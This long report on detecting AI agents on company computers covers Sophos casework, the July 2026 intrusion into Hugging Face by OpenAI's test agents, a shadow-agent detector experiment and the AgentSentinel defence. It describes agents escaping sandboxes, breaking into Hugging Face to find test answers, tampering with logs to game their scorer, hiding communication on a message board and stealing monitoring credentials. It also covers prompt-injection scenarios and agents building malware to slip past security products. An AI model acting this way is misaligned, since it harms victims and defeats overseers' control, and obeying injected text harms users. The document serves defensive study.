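The Hacker News would make no such exceptions for credentials, advising companies not to let an agent inherit full access to password stores just because its user has it. Elastic's data shows why even that policy needs some judgement. An exception that lets Claude Code read its own login token from the Mac's Keychain is fairly safe. Fishbein describes an agent that copied the whole Keychain to a temporary file to find its own credentials, which briefly exposed every other secret in it. An exception for all Keychain access by the agent would have suppressed alerts for both actions.

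Companies can also change what the agents do instead of changing the rules. They can turn off the mode that skips permission prompts, forbid particular skills, or give agents an approved way to install common software so the agents don't have to improvise with Windows tools. Fishbein recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine, partly because this separates their activity from the user's. That would have prevented many of Sophos's examples, since a virtual machine without the user's browser data has nothing for the agent to decrypt. But companies would need another way to monitor what happens inside, as Anthropic's customers discovered with Cowork.

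## What detected real attacks in 2025 and 2026

Alerts on harmless agents show how noisy a rule is, but actual intrusions are better evidence of whether it would stop an attacker. Sophos has reviewed a year of its own cases. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and both companies have since described how they discovered the intrusion.

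### A year of cases at Sophos

Sophos runs a managed detection and response (MDR) service, whose analysts monitor customers' alerts and respond to intrusions. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* covers 86 cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that were tagged for AI involvement. Sophos confirmed 34 of them as hostile. In another 25, harmless developer tools had triggered behavioural detections, and the remaining 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Without the incidental cases, 25 of 59, or 42 per cent, were false positives.

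Sophos added four cases from its analysts' other investigations, bringing the total to 38. In 30 of these, criminals had passed off malware as AI software, most often as Claude. Typically, someone searching for a coding tool clicked on an advertisement, landed on a copy of the vendor's site, and followed installation instructions that installed malware instead. The effective protections detected familiar ways of delivering malware and familiar behaviour once it ran, without needing any AI-specific information.

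Patterns written in advance worked in these 30 cases, but the cases are weak evidence about computer-use agents. The victims wanted an AI tool and got ordinary malware, so the attacker wasn't working through an agent.

In two other cases, which are closer to NVIDIA's demonstration with Cursor, a malicious package connected with AI development ran on a customer's machine. Sophos couldn't establish whether a person or an agent had installed it. The process tree should often show this, and Sophos doesn't explain why it didn't here. If an agent did install either package, that case would be a real example of an agent bringing in an attacker's code during its work.

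In three cases, attackers used AI themselves. One had a coding agent write a program for controlling victims' computers remotely. The attacker got into a financial company through a machine that Sophos's service didn't cover, then moved to covered machines, where behavioural detection flagged the program on arrival. A newly written program is unlikely to have had a file signature, so this is a good example of a behavioural rule catching something new. In another, a ransomware attack, the scripts looked machine-written, but Sophos calls that evidence circumstantial and thinks a person ran the intrusion.

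The last of the three cases is the most worrying for people who write detection rules. Sophos's *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who had about a dozen agents write malware and test it against products from Sophos and other vendors. The agents produced nearly 80 modules, and Sophos estimates they did weeks of work in days. The agents claimed in their notes that almost everything got past the products, but Sophos says the evidence didn't fully support this. The attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware.

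Hand's argument depends on agents varying by accident, but these agents varied their malware on purpose and kept what worked. People have always been able to test malware this way, but with agents it takes much less effort. This will probably weaken rules that match one particular route more than rules that match unavoidable steps.

### Attacks missing from the casework

Sophos found no confirmed case of malware that gets commands from a language model while it runs, though the company names LAMEHUG as a public example. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported that LAMEHUG used an open model hosted on Hugging Face to generate its commands. It attributed the malware with medium confidence to the Russian hacking group APT28.

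LAMEHUG comes fairly close to what Hand fears, because nobody can read its commands in the program before it runs. Sophos says this makes static analysis (examining a program without running it) far less useful. Traffic to AI services then becomes one of the few reliable clues. This traffic would stand out on a computer without AI tools, but much less on one where a coding agent contacts such services all day.

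Analysts can still write a file signature for the LAMEHUG malware once they have examined it. LAMEHUG also used its commands to collect information about Windows machines, and a behavioural rule can look for several such look-ups close together, even if the model generates different wording each time.

Sophos also found no confirmed case of an agent running an attack with minimal human involvement, but other companies have reported such cases. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored attackers had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, with the agent doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Fortune (2026) reports that Sysdig claims to have documented the first completely autonomous ransomware attack. Such attacks may be rare, but one vendor's casework is not enough to conclude that they don't happen.

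All casework leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and Sophos's count also leaves out those where nobody noticed that AI was involved. The count alone therefore can't show Sophos's recall, the share of attacks it caught. If Sophos had caught 38 attacks, its recall would have been 95 per cent if there had been 40 in total, but only 9.5 per cent if there had been 400.

Sophos's tag picked up none of the three cases in which attackers used AI themselves, so it may have missed others. Those three were among four cases that analysts added later. All 34 confirmed cases with the tag involved the abuse of AI products or brands. A script that a model wrote may look like any other script, which would make it harder to label as an AI case than a fake installer with "Claude" in its name.

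Sophos acknowledges that its telemetry often doesn't show AI use, and that attacks that use AI are probably more common than any vendor can prove. It learned about the dozen agents only because the attacker left the development files on a machine that Sophos could examine.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face case largely avoids this problem because investigators had records from both the attacking side and the victim. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards that could have hidden the models' abilities. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes without internet access, but they found flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages and used it to escape. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their tasks.

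According to a technical report from OpenAI, the agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They ran their first command there about eleven and a half hours later. Less than 13 hours after that, they had gone from one compromised server process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. The intrusion lasted about 58 hours. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut off their network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* by the technology firm noze.

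Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's anomaly-detection system raised the alarm. A language model in that system separates real signals from everyday noise in security data, and a combination of these signals revealed the break-in. The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert that a person acted on, so the 58 hours measure how long the company took to stop the attack, not to notice it.

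Hugging Face should have responded to the warning faster. Several layers of its security software had produced signals, but according to noze, the system didn't combine them or raise their priority enough during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports instead that the system combined the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

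The volume of activity probably made the signals harder to interpret. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including those on an outside machine that the agents used as a base. *Attacker Work Effort Finally Has a Unit*, by dyb, relays Hugging Face's timeline, which describes a successful path hidden among thousands of failed attempts. According to SANS, a security training organisation, each of the early probes on its own fell below the threshold for escalation.

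An alert on one of these failed attempts would have been a true positive, unlike the false positives in Sophos's week of telemetry. Each failure also gave defenders another chance to detect the attack. An attacker who makes thousands of attempts should therefore be easier to catch, provided the defenders' system combines weak signals.

Other clues were of limited use. The agents passed instructions and stolen data through ordinary public websites, which a site reputation check would not have flagged. They also encoded much of what they took, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

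### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company admitted in its report that it missed some signs and failed to act on others. The table lists the main warnings at both companies.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or discovery | Response |
|---|---|---|
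| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The agents continue to exchange messages in June |
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about a port sweep on the internal network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI receives an alert after agents overload the package service | Responders take the service offline, rebuild it and block the flaws they have found; tests resume on 7 July |
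| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face's security software produces signals of a break-in | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access on 13 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual identity-related requests | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored elsewhere | The two companies connect their investigations |

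In a port sweep, a program tries many network connections to find out which services respond. Intruders have done this for decades, and a defender can easily describe it in a rule. OpenAI doesn't say how its tool recognised the sweep, but the alert came two weeks before the break-in and identified the right agents.

The responders also correctly traced the activity to an OpenAI evaluation, and they knew that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. They apparently let the run continue because they had this explanation, although it didn't establish that the agents were staying within their task. A company makes much the same mistake when it exempts everything a known agent does from a detection rule.

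The response on 5 July was more serious. Responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of the package service, so the responders rebuilt it. But according to OpenAI, the people leading the incident response didn't yet understand the message board's importance. On 8 July, the day after testing resumed, agents reached the internet again through another flaw and set up a new message board.

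Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents also tried to trick the program that scored their work, partly by tampering with logs. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use. That is reassuring, because investigators who rely on an agent's record need to know that the agent can't edit it.

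The alert on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, not the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. The response came five and a half hours after the alert, which is reasonable for a Sunday. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and gained full control of an underlying server.

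Attribution took longer than containment. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attackers had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some logins that OpenAI's agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. The same OpenAI server name and outside storage account also appeared in both investigations. OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after they had entered Hugging Face, by matching records rather than by recognising how its models behave.

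OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning more widely, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary tests, its Auto-review feature in Codex would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Elastic has matched each stage of the attack to detection rules that it already sells. These claims are plausible, but they all come from companies describing their own products after learning what happened. Even if a rule had matched a stage of the attack, someone would still have had to act on the alert, which is the step that failed after the June alert.

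### Did existing detections catch the activity?

Sophos discusses the Hugging Face intrusion together with Anthropic's disclosure that its models had entered real production systems in three incidents during evaluations. Sophos writes that "in both cases, detections already in place caught the activity", but the evidence only partly supports this claim.

Hugging Face's existing system detected the break-in, and its staff ended it. By then, the agents had read five datasets that contained test solutions, collected many of the company's logins and downloaded private source code. OpenAI's existing tools also raised alerts in June and early July, but the company didn't recognise the Hugging Face attack while it was going on.

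The statement has much less support in Anthropic's case. Sophos says that Anthropic found the three cases in a review of 141,006 evaluation runs, which sounds like a later search through stored records rather than an alarm at the time. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the evaluations dated back to April, so some of the activity may have gone unrecognised for months. Sophos doesn't name any detection that caught it, or say whether the three organisations noticed anything themselves. It says that the oldest of the three models kept attacking after it reached a real system, while the newest stopped on its own.

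Anthropic's review has one advantage over Sophos's casework because it started from the runs rather than the alerts. It found three cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. That rate measures how often the models crossed a boundary in those tests. Calculating a detection rate would require knowing what the victims' security software recorded.

### What the cases mean for Hand's claim

Hand's claim that signature-based detection "completely falls apart" is too strong for these cases. Behavioural detection flagged a custom program that a coding agent had written, and an ordinary alert exposed OpenAI's agents two weeks before they entered Hugging Face. Much of the failure at OpenAI and Hugging Face came after detection, when people or software gave the signals too little weight.

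The cases also only partly support the use of patterns written in advance. Hugging Face credits a language model that sorted and combined signals, and its public disclosure doesn't list the rules that produced them. Sophos describes a similar division of labour in its own service. Over two weeks, a series of detectors reduced 11.8 trillion recorded events to 81,573 serious alerts, among which Sophos found a real attack that stole information. The detectors included simple pattern matching, rules that connect several events, and machine-learning models. Sophos argues that language models should investigate what such a system finds, not replace it. A language model could hardly read trillions of events, so a defender who relies on one for judgement still needs a method that needs less computation to choose what it reads.

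The Hugging Face attack is also limited as evidence about office computers, because OpenAI's agents ran on its research servers and attacked other servers. They had no employee's files, open browser or working habits to blend in with. No outsider had hijacked them, and they behaved most like the overeager agents in Anthropic's internal log. On an employee's laptop, some of the same actions could pass for legitimate work, and the person reading the alerts would have even more reason to accept a harmless explanation.

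To test Hand's claim directly, investigators would need a case in which someone hijacked an agent on a user's own computer, as well as a record of the agent's actions from a source other than the detector. None of Sophos's 38 cases is known to involve such a hijacking. The two malicious packages are the most likely candidates, but Sophos couldn't tell whether an agent was involved.

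## Telling an agent from ordinary software: the Agent Detector experiment

Sophos couldn't tell whether an agent had installed the two malicious packages in its casework, and a company may not know that an agent is running on one of its laptops. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) ask whether software can find unapproved agents. They wrote a Windows detector called Agent Detector, published its code, and tested it on scripts that imitate agents.

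IDM's *Shadow AI Agents Pose Security Risk* cites a Microsoft estimate that 29 per cent of employees use unapproved agents, though Microsoft also sells software for finding them. A well-known agent is fairly easy to find. On Canale's workstation, Claude Code left a program file, a connection to Anthropic, the command shells it had started, an editor extension, settings folders and a history folder. A home-made agent can be a few dozen lines of Python that send text to a model and run the commands it returns. Windows lists it as python.exe, like any other Python script. In the experiment, such a script left only two useful traces, a network connection and a shell.

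Canale and Soulis also worry that unapproved agents multiply. These agents write scripts and automations that are also unapproved, and some of these call an AI model and can create more. In a simple mathematical model, the number of unapproved tools grows exponentially once σφ > δ. Here φ is the share of the tools that can create others, σ is how many each of those creates per month, and δ is the share of all tools that the organisation retires per month. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the tools each create one new tool every two months, the organisation has to retire more than 10 per cent of its tools a month to keep the total bounded. It has to find a tool before it can deliberately retire it. Nobody has measured σ, and Canale and Soulis don't claim that any organisation has passed the threshold.

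### Behavioural twins

If an agent has no recognisable name, a detector could look for what it does. An obvious rule would flag any Python process that has an internet connection and has started a shell. But many of the tools that developers use all day also download files and run scripts through a shell, including npm install, the standard command for installing JavaScript packages.

Canale and Soulis turn this difficulty into a short formal argument. They write the footprint of a running program p as a pair:

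x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

The first part, β, is behaviour, including the process tree, file changes, and the number, timing and volume of network connections. The second part, ι, is identity, meaning any text that names a particular product or service, such as a publisher's name or a web address. Generic names such as python.exe count as behaviour because they show only what kind of program is running.

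Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector f that uses only behaviour receives the same input for both, so f(a) = f(b). If a is an agent and b is not, the detector must either flag both and produce a false positive, or flag neither and miss the agent. For example, one script might contact Anthropic every five seconds and pass a command to a shell each time, while its twin does the same with the Python Package Index.

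The paper calls this result trivial, and it follows directly from the definitions. How often real programs are twins, or nearly so, is an empirical question. Canale and Soulis accept that a detector with richer information about behaviour might separate them. For instance, a model's reply arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent tends to start its next command soon after the reply ends, a pattern that a package installer would not be expected to show.

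Research suggests that patterns in encrypted traffic can help identify agents and models. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, found that timing and volume alone could distinguish agent behaviours. Their system achieved an F1 score of 0.866 (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) when identifying which agent had produced a recording. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, calculated 176 statistics from the size, direction and timing of data packets without reading their contents. They identified the answering model with 97.7 per cent accuracy, averaged equally over the models. Both results concern telling agents or models apart from each other, which may be easier or harder than telling an agent from an installer. Traffic analysis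 also needs equipment that captures traffic on the network, and it doesn't reveal which process or user on the laptop was responsible.

"Behavioural" also has a stricter meaning in the twin argument than it does for security companies. The argument applies only to rules that ignore a program's identity altogether, and many commercial behavioural rules take identity into account. Sophos's rule about the startup folder, for example, exempts trusted installers, which it has to identify first.

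### How Agent Detector combines identity and behaviour

Agent Detector runs once an hour and reads information that Windows already keeps, such as the lists of running processes and open connections. It doesn't read prompts or the contents of documents, and it never blocks anything. If it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice about the company's AI policy, which the user has to acknowledge.

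It first tries to identify the service at the other end of each connection. Windows records only a numerical address, and Agent Detector has two ways to match that address to an AI service:

- A few providers publish addresses that they use for nothing else. Anthropic does this, so a connection to one of its addresses is good evidence by itself.
- For other providers, Agent Detector uses the computer's record of recent name lookups. Before a program connects to a named server, Windows normally looks up the server's address and stores the answer for a short time. Agent Detector checks whether the name of a known AI service recently led to the address in question.

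The second method is less certain, because many providers use a content-delivery network, which serves many unrelated sites from the same addresses. A connection identified only this way gets a low confidence rating and doesn't trigger a notice.

Agent Detector then looks for a shell or an interpreter among the children and grandchildren of the connected process. If it finds one, it reports a probable agent with medium confidence. A chat program would normally fail this second test because it connects to a model but runs no commands, and an ordinary build tool would fail the first. Other rules check for local models, automated browsers, and settings that redirect an agent's requests to an unfamiliar server.

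Agent Detector relies on a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services, so it is itself signature-based in the broad sense. Canale and Soulis say someone has to maintain the catalogue much like an antivirus signature list. An earlier version lacked some of Anthropic's addresses, and the personal agent OpenClaw appeared after they designed the catalogue.

These patterns avoid the problem Hand described, though, because a rule that looks for a known AI service and a shell doesn't depend on which commands the agent runs. An agent can still escape the rule by reaching the model another way or by not using a shell, and a badly timed scan can miss an agent that has changed nothing.

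### The test bench

The experiment's 12 synthetic agents were scripts in Python, JavaScript and PowerShell, and no language model was involved. Most of them contacted a real AI service every five seconds with an invalid key, were rejected, and sent a harmless command to a shell that stayed open. This reproduced the connection and the shell at no cost, but not the varied behaviour of a real agent.

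Some of the scripts were designed to be hard to detect. One used a local server that simulated a model, so it made no outside connection. Another controlled a browser instead of a shell, and a third ran under a renamed copy of its interpreter. An intermittent agent made a call every ten seconds, closed the connection five seconds later, and started a new short-lived shell each time.

The bench also included three AI components that weren't agents. One process loaded a file named like a library for running models, another offered tools for agents, and the third queried a model but could not act on its answers.

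Three of the nine harmless workloads were behavioural twins, which ran the same scripts as three of the agents but contacted ordinary services. Five were common programming jobs, such as installing packages and building software. The last was a PowerShell loop that had inherited a setting for an AI service but did not use it.

Each test lasted about half a minute, during which Agent Detector scanned three times and three simpler detectors checked about once a second. Canale and Soulis ran the full set of tests on one Windows 11 laptop, five times with a standard user's permissions and five times with an administrator's.

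### Results

The table gives the results for the standard user. A detection counts if it happened in at least three of the five runs. Recall and precision exclude the three AI components.

| Detector | What it flags | Agents found | Harmless workloads flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name matching | A program with the file name of a known AI tool | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 0% | Undefined |
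| Narrow behavioural rule | An interpreter with an outside web connection and a shell | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 75% | 69% |
| Broad behavioural rule | Any program with an outside web connection and a shell | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 83% | 71% |
| Agent Detector | A known AI service combined with other evidence | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 100% | 100% |

The narrow rule, for example, raised 9 correct alerts and 4 false ones, so its precision is 9 / (9 + 4), or 69 per cent. Name matching raised no alerts, so its precision is 0 / 0, which is undefined.

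Name matching could not have found any of these agents, because none was a known product. The same method did find real AI tools installed on the laptop, so its score of zero shows only that a list of product names doesn't cover home-made scripts.

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as they had to, but they also flagged npm install. The npm result is more informative because nobody designed that command to resemble an agent. Outside the bench, the broad rule also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows' own desktop program, which both keep connections open and start shells. It correctly flagged Claude Code for the same reason. Both rules missed the agent with a local model and the one that controlled a browser, and the narrow rule also missed the renamed interpreter.

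Agent Detector had a perfect score, but it did not find every agent in every run. It found ten agents in all five runs, and the agent that contacted OpenAI and the intermittent one in three runs each. Overall, it succeeded in 56 of 60 attempts, or 93 per cent. With administrator permissions, it found 11 of the 12 agents in most runs. It missed the intermittent one every time because the scans happened to fall just after the agent had closed its connection, not because of the extra permissions.

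Agent Detector's rule for a known model service plus a shell accounted for ten of the 12 detections. It found the browser-controlling agent through its connection to Anthropic and the browser it had started, and the intermittent agent mostly through its connection alone. Because a connection shows that a program communicates with a model but not that it acts on the replies, Agent Detector also flagged the script that queried a model and did nothing with the answers.

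Agent Detector also flagged the other two AI components, as its designers intended, since a company may want to know about those too. If a company wanted alerts only about agents and counted the components as mistakes, precision would be 80 per cent (12 out of 15) for Agent Detector, 64 per cent for the narrow rule and 67 per cent for the broad rule.

Precision also depends on which programs the researchers put in the bench. Without the three twins, the narrow rule would have had one false alert and a precision of 90 per cent. With ten more twins, its precision would have been 39 per cent. The share of harmless programs that look like agents in a real office is unknown, so neither figure predicts how often the rule would be wrong there.

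Canale and Soulis say that the bench is too small to rank the detectors. At the 95 per cent confidence level, even 12 detections out of 12 are compatible with a true recall as low as 74 per cent. For the narrow rule, the range is 43 to 95 per cent, so the two ranges overlap widely.

The researchers also changed two of Agent Detector's rules after seeing how it performed on the bench. The first version wrongly flagged the PowerShell loop with the inherited setting because it treated that setting as proof of a connection to a model. The second version missed all four agents whose providers used content-delivery networks, so it could detect at most 8 of the 12. The cause was an error in how the program searched the record of name lookups. The researchers had first blamed a lack of permissions, but the program failed the same way with administrator permissions. The final version handles all five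 cases, but they are not independent tests because the researchers used them to correct it.

### Where Agent Detector fails

Timing is Agent Detector's main weakness. The test bench scanned each agent within seconds of its start, while the name lookup was still on record, but a company would scan once an hour. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept connections open to four providers behind content-delivery networks and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. Over three repetitions, Agent Detector identified the service in 168 of 288 scans. It identified none after 295 seconds, although every connection was still open. Records for OpenAI lasted no more than a minute, and in one repetition Agent Detector never identified that connection.

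An hourly scan will often miss the lookup record it needs to identify an agent's connection. Suppose an agent opens one connection and keeps it open for an hour, and no other program looks up the same name. If the record lasts five minutes, a scan at a random moment in that hour has a 5 in 60 chance, or about 8 per cent, of finding it. For a one-minute record, the chance is under 2 per cent. An agent that reconnects often is easier to identify because each new connection can bring a fresh lookup. The scan doesn't have this problem with agents that use Anthropic's dedicated addresses.

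The intermittent agent used Anthropic, and Agent Detector found it in 15 of 40 scans at random moments, or 38 per cent. One detection is enough to show that an agent is in use. If such an agent worked through eight hourly scans, each with an independent 38 per cent chance of finding it, at least one would succeed about 98 per cent of the time. But only 4 of the 40 scans caught the connection and a shell together, which Agent Detector would need to identify an agent whose provider is behind a content-delivery network. At 10 per cent per scan, the chance of at least one detection in eight scans falls to about 57 per cent.

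Three further tests, which don't count towards the scores in the table, probed other limits:

- **Short-lived agents.** An agent that ran for five seconds had gone before the scan. Windows' own history can show an administrator that Python ran, but not that the script was an agent.
- **Undeclared relays.** A relay is a server that passes requests on to a model provider. One agent used a relay that was neither in the catalogue nor named in any setting, so Agent Detector couldn't recognise it as an AI service. Both behavioural rules did flag this agent, but they would have flagged a harmless twin too.
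- **Agents inside a Linux subsystem.** Windows can run Linux programs in a built-in virtual machine. No detector in the experiment found an agent there, since its processes and connections don't appear in Windows' own lists. Anthropic's customers had much the same problem with Cowork.

Continuous recording could solve some of these problems. Sysmon, a Windows logging tool, can record each name lookup and the process that made it, and EDR products collect similar data. A rule could then flag any process that looks up an AI service and later starts a shell, even if the process runs for only a few seconds. Canale and Soulis suggest this approach but didn't test it. It wouldn't help with an unknown relay or the Linux subsystem, and the organisation would have to store and process far more data than it does with an hourly scan, which takes about 0.15 seconds.

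### Detecting presence and detecting misuse

Agent Detector's results show how well it detects an agent's presence on a machine. It isn't designed to detect misuse, and the results don't measure that. The following examples apply its rules to four situations that the experiment didn't include.

| Situation | What Agent Detector would probably report |
|---|---|
| An approved agent does what its user asked | An approved agent is running |
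| An attacker hijacks the same agent | An approved agent is running |
| An employee writes a useful agent without permission | An unapproved agent is running |
| An intruder uses ordinary malware | Nothing |

In NVIDIA's demonstration, for instance, Agent Detector would have listed Cursor as running both before and after the agent installed the attacker's package. Checking identity as well as behaviour doesn't distinguish a hijacked agent from a normal one, because both are the same program, contact the same model provider, and may differ only in who gave the instruction.

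The two questions overlap when malware itself uses a language model. LAMEHUG obtained its commands from a model hosted on Hugging Face, whose model services are in Agent Detector's catalogue. If a scan had found LAMEHUG with a connection to those services and a shell, Agent Detector might well have reported it as an unapproved agent. An analyst would still have had to determine whether it was malware or an employee's experiment.

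Knowing which agents are present is still useful, since a company can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about. But "active" in a report doesn't always mean that someone is using the agent. With administrator permissions, Agent Detector listed background services belonging to Cowork and Codex as active, and these run even when nobody is using the agents.

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint has separate functions for detecting agents and detecting their misuse. The preview documentation describes a discovery feature that lists the agents on each device by user and type. It covered 23 named products and extensions, and by October 2026 Defender could recognise up to 60 types, according to Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026). This growth shows how quickly a catalogue of agents goes out of date. The documentation describes no method for finding home-made scripts, which have no product name.

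To address misuse, Microsoft offers a second feature called runtime protection. It uses hooks, which are points where an agent lets outside software inspect its activity. Defender receives the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each result before the agent acts on it. It scans them for prompt injection and can block the action or record an alert. This gives Defender information that a standard endpoint record lacks, including the user's prompt.

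The preview supported only Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent, though Microsoft has since announced that it is extending runtime protection on Windows. The preview's documentation gives no detection or false-positive rates. A scan for hidden instructions may also miss an intruder who opens an employee's agent and types an ordinary request, because the request contains no hidden instructions. A home-made agent has no hooks unless its author adds them, and without hooks, a company that finds the agent with Agent Detector couldn't inspect it in this way.

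## Checking an agent's actions against the user's request: AgentSentinel

A company that has found every agent on its laptops still doesn't know whose instructions each one is following. In the hardest case, even a full record of the agent's behaviour doesn't show this. Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to compare a draft contract with the terms on the supplier's website. The agent opens the web page and then the draft. On Tuesday, the user asks only for a summary of the same page, but someone has since added hidden text that tells AI systems to read the draft as well. The agent again opens the page and then the draft, so on both days the same program has contacted the same servers and read the same file under the same login.

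The argument about behavioural twins, two different programs that behave alike, also applies to two runs of one program, although Canale and Soulis don't take it that far. In their notation, the two runs have the same behaviour, β, and the same identity, ι. A detector that uses only these inputs computes the same f(β, ι) for both runs, so it must be wrong about one of them. To tell them apart, it needs a third input, κ, for the task context, which would show that only Monday's request covers the draft.

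Most real hijackings are probably easier to detect, because the attacker usually needs the agent to send the file's contents somewhere. But the destination may be approved, as in the Cowork case, and a detector that waits for the connection has less time to stop the theft.

### How AgentSentinel halts and checks an operation

Hand wanted detectors to check whether the user had requested an action. *AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Linux system that does this while the action is on hold. An addition to the agent's harness, 170 lines of Python in the paper's version, passes on the user's request and the conversation so far. A tracer in the kernel, the core of the operating system, records what the agent's processes do.

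The tracer's 16 probes cover processes that start, end or kill other processes; files that a process opens, deletes or renames; and incoming and outgoing network connections. The tracer follows the agent's main process and its descendants, so it also picks up programs that the agent starts indirectly. The harness has no command to turn tracing off once it has begun, which makes it harder for a hijacked agent to disable the monitoring.

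Before each tool call, the harness sends any new messages to a monitoring server, and the tool starts without waiting for approval. If one of the tool's processes attempts an operation the policy treats as sensitive, the tracer suspends that process. An auditor then decides what to do with it.

The auditor first applies fixed rules, such as one that stops the agent's processes from killing the auditor. If the rules don't decide whether to allow an operation, it checks a cache of operations it has already approved. An approval can hold for the next use only, for the current task, or for all tasks. When the task changes, the auditor keeps only the approvals for all tasks.

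If the cache has no answer, the auditor sends a language model the suspended operation, the chain of processes that led to it, and a short summary of the task. The model decides whether to resume or terminate the process and gives an explanation. If it terminates the process, the tool call fails, and AgentSentinel adds a security alert to the error message. The agent reads the alert and can try something safer.

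On Tuesday, the model's input would include both the user's request for a summary of a web page and the agent's pending attempt to open a contract. The model might still allow this, since agents often open files for context, but it would have the information needed to refuse.

The checks can't go on indefinitely, because a tool call that takes too long fails. In the experiments, each process had an audit budget of 110 seconds. Once that runs out, the tracer stops halting the process and only logs its actions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that malicious operations could get through this way if a single tool call contains very many sensitive steps.

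### Results on BadComputerUse

To test the system, Hu and colleagues built BadComputerUse, a set of 60 attack scenarios. Ten come from AgentDojo, an older benchmark for prompt injection. The other 50 fall into six categories:

- instructions that an attacker adds to the user's request
- tasks that target the agent's own files and processes
- hidden triggers that make the model misbehave
- malicious text in files or in replies from servers
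- tasks that exploit a model's tendency to invent things, such as software packages that don't exist
- tampered versions of everyday programs

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 87 per cent of the time on average across Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. Those successes came mostly from the six new categories, in which attacks worked at least 90 per cent of the time with every model. The AgentDojo attacks worked between 10 and 50 per cent of the time. All four models are now old, so the 87 per cent average is a poor guide to how often current agents would comply.

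The next table gives the averages over the four models for each defence. The rows don't add up to 100 per cent because in some runs the agent failed its task or the attack failed by itself.

| Defence | How it works | Successful defence | Harmless operations refused | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | Marks off the user's task and tells the model to follow only that | 9.6% | 0% | 81.2% |
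| Prompt Guard | A small classifier looks for injected instructions | 15.0% | 2.5% | 75.8% |
| Instruction prevention | Rewrites the request to stress the original goal | 21.3% | 0.8% | 67.5% |
| Llama Guard | A safety model classifies content and tool use | 28.8% | 33.8% | 34.2% |
| Tool-Use Guard | A language model reviews each tool call in context | 29.2% | 9.6% | 56.2% |
| AgentSentinel | Reviews sensitive operations with both context and system traces | 79.6% | 10.8% | 4.2% |

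Tool-Use Guard is the most informative comparison because it is AgentSentinel without the tracer. The model that reviewed the tool calls had the user's request and still missed more than half of the attacks. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to view a file with an unfamiliar tool, but the tool ran whatever it received. The tool call looked harmless, and only the tracer showed what the tool did next.

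Hu and colleagues didn't test the tracer without the user's request. Their results show that task context isn't enough without system traces, but not how much the context adds. Many of the attacks, such as a basic file-listing program opening a remote connection, would look suspicious whatever the user had asked for. The auditor judges general safety as well as whether an action fits the request. It once refused a deletion the user had asked for because the agent's command could have removed more than intended. The tests don't cover the contract example, where an otherwise harmless action is wrong only because of what the user requested.

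The percentages are consistent with 240 runs, one for each combination of scenario and model. AgentSentinel defended successfully in 191, refused harmless operations in 26 and missed the attack in 10. The results depended heavily on the model, which served as both agent and auditor. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, AgentSentinel succeeded in 58 of 60 scenarios, missed two attacks and had no false alarms, but with GPT-4-Turbo it succeeded in 37.

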